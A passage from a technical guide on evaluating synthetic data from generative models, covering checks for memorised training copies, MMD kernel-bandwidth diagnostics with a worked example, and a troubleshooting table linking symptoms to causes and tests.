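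The last check is for copies of the training data. As Ravuri and Vinyals note, a generator that memorises its training set gets the same classification accuracy score as the real data, and FID has the same weakness. For graphs, a program can count exact copies. Krimmel, Wiens and colleagues found that about 3% of the tree-like "lobster" graphs from one diffusion model were already in its training set. For images, one can measure the distance in feature space from each synthetic example to the nearest training example, and do the same for held-out real examples. If the smallest distances are clearly smaller for the synthetic examples, the generator is probably copying. Copies give the learner no new information, and they defeat the purpose of synthetic data when the real data are private.

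### When a check fails

Most symptoms have several possible causes, and a quick experiment can usually separate them. For example, a loss may stay flat because the kernel is too narrow. If the real readings follow N(0, 1) and the synthetic ones N(10, 1), a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 gives an MMD² of 1.155, and moving all the synthetic readings one unit closer lowers it by only about 0.000002. At bandwidth 10, the same move lowers it from 0.77 to 0.65. If a wider bandwidth and a larger batch change nothing, one can leave out the generator and move the synthetic feature vectors directly by gradient descent. If the loss then falls, the kernel works and the problem is in the generator or its connection to the loss.

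| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Loss flat from the start | Bandwidth too narrow; batch too small for the number of features; no usable gradient reaching the generator | Widen the bandwidth, then enlarge the batch, then move the feature vectors directly. The first step that makes the loss fall identifies the cause. |
| Loss near zero, but poor samples | Bandwidth too wide; encoder discards the fault | Score the same samples at bandwidths from a tenth of the median distance to ten times it, then with another encoder. If only the new encoder reveals the fault, the first one discards it. |
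| Low discrepancy, but poor accuracy on real data | Wrong labels; different class proportions; missing rare cases; learner relies on details that the encoder discards | Compare the labels with the predictions of a classifier trained on real data, count the classes, and break accuracy down by class. Then train a small classifier on the encoder's features. If it does well on real data, the last cause is likely. |
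| Gains vanish with a new encoder | Generator overfitted the old encoder; new encoder misses a real improvement | Train the learner with and without the matching term. If accuracy on real data rises, the improvement is real. |
| Gains vanish with a smaller batch | Sample-size bias or noise in the score; noisy gradients during training | Score one fixed generator with small and large samples. If the score changes, the evaluation is at fault. If not, retrain with both batch sizes and score both generators on the same large sample. |
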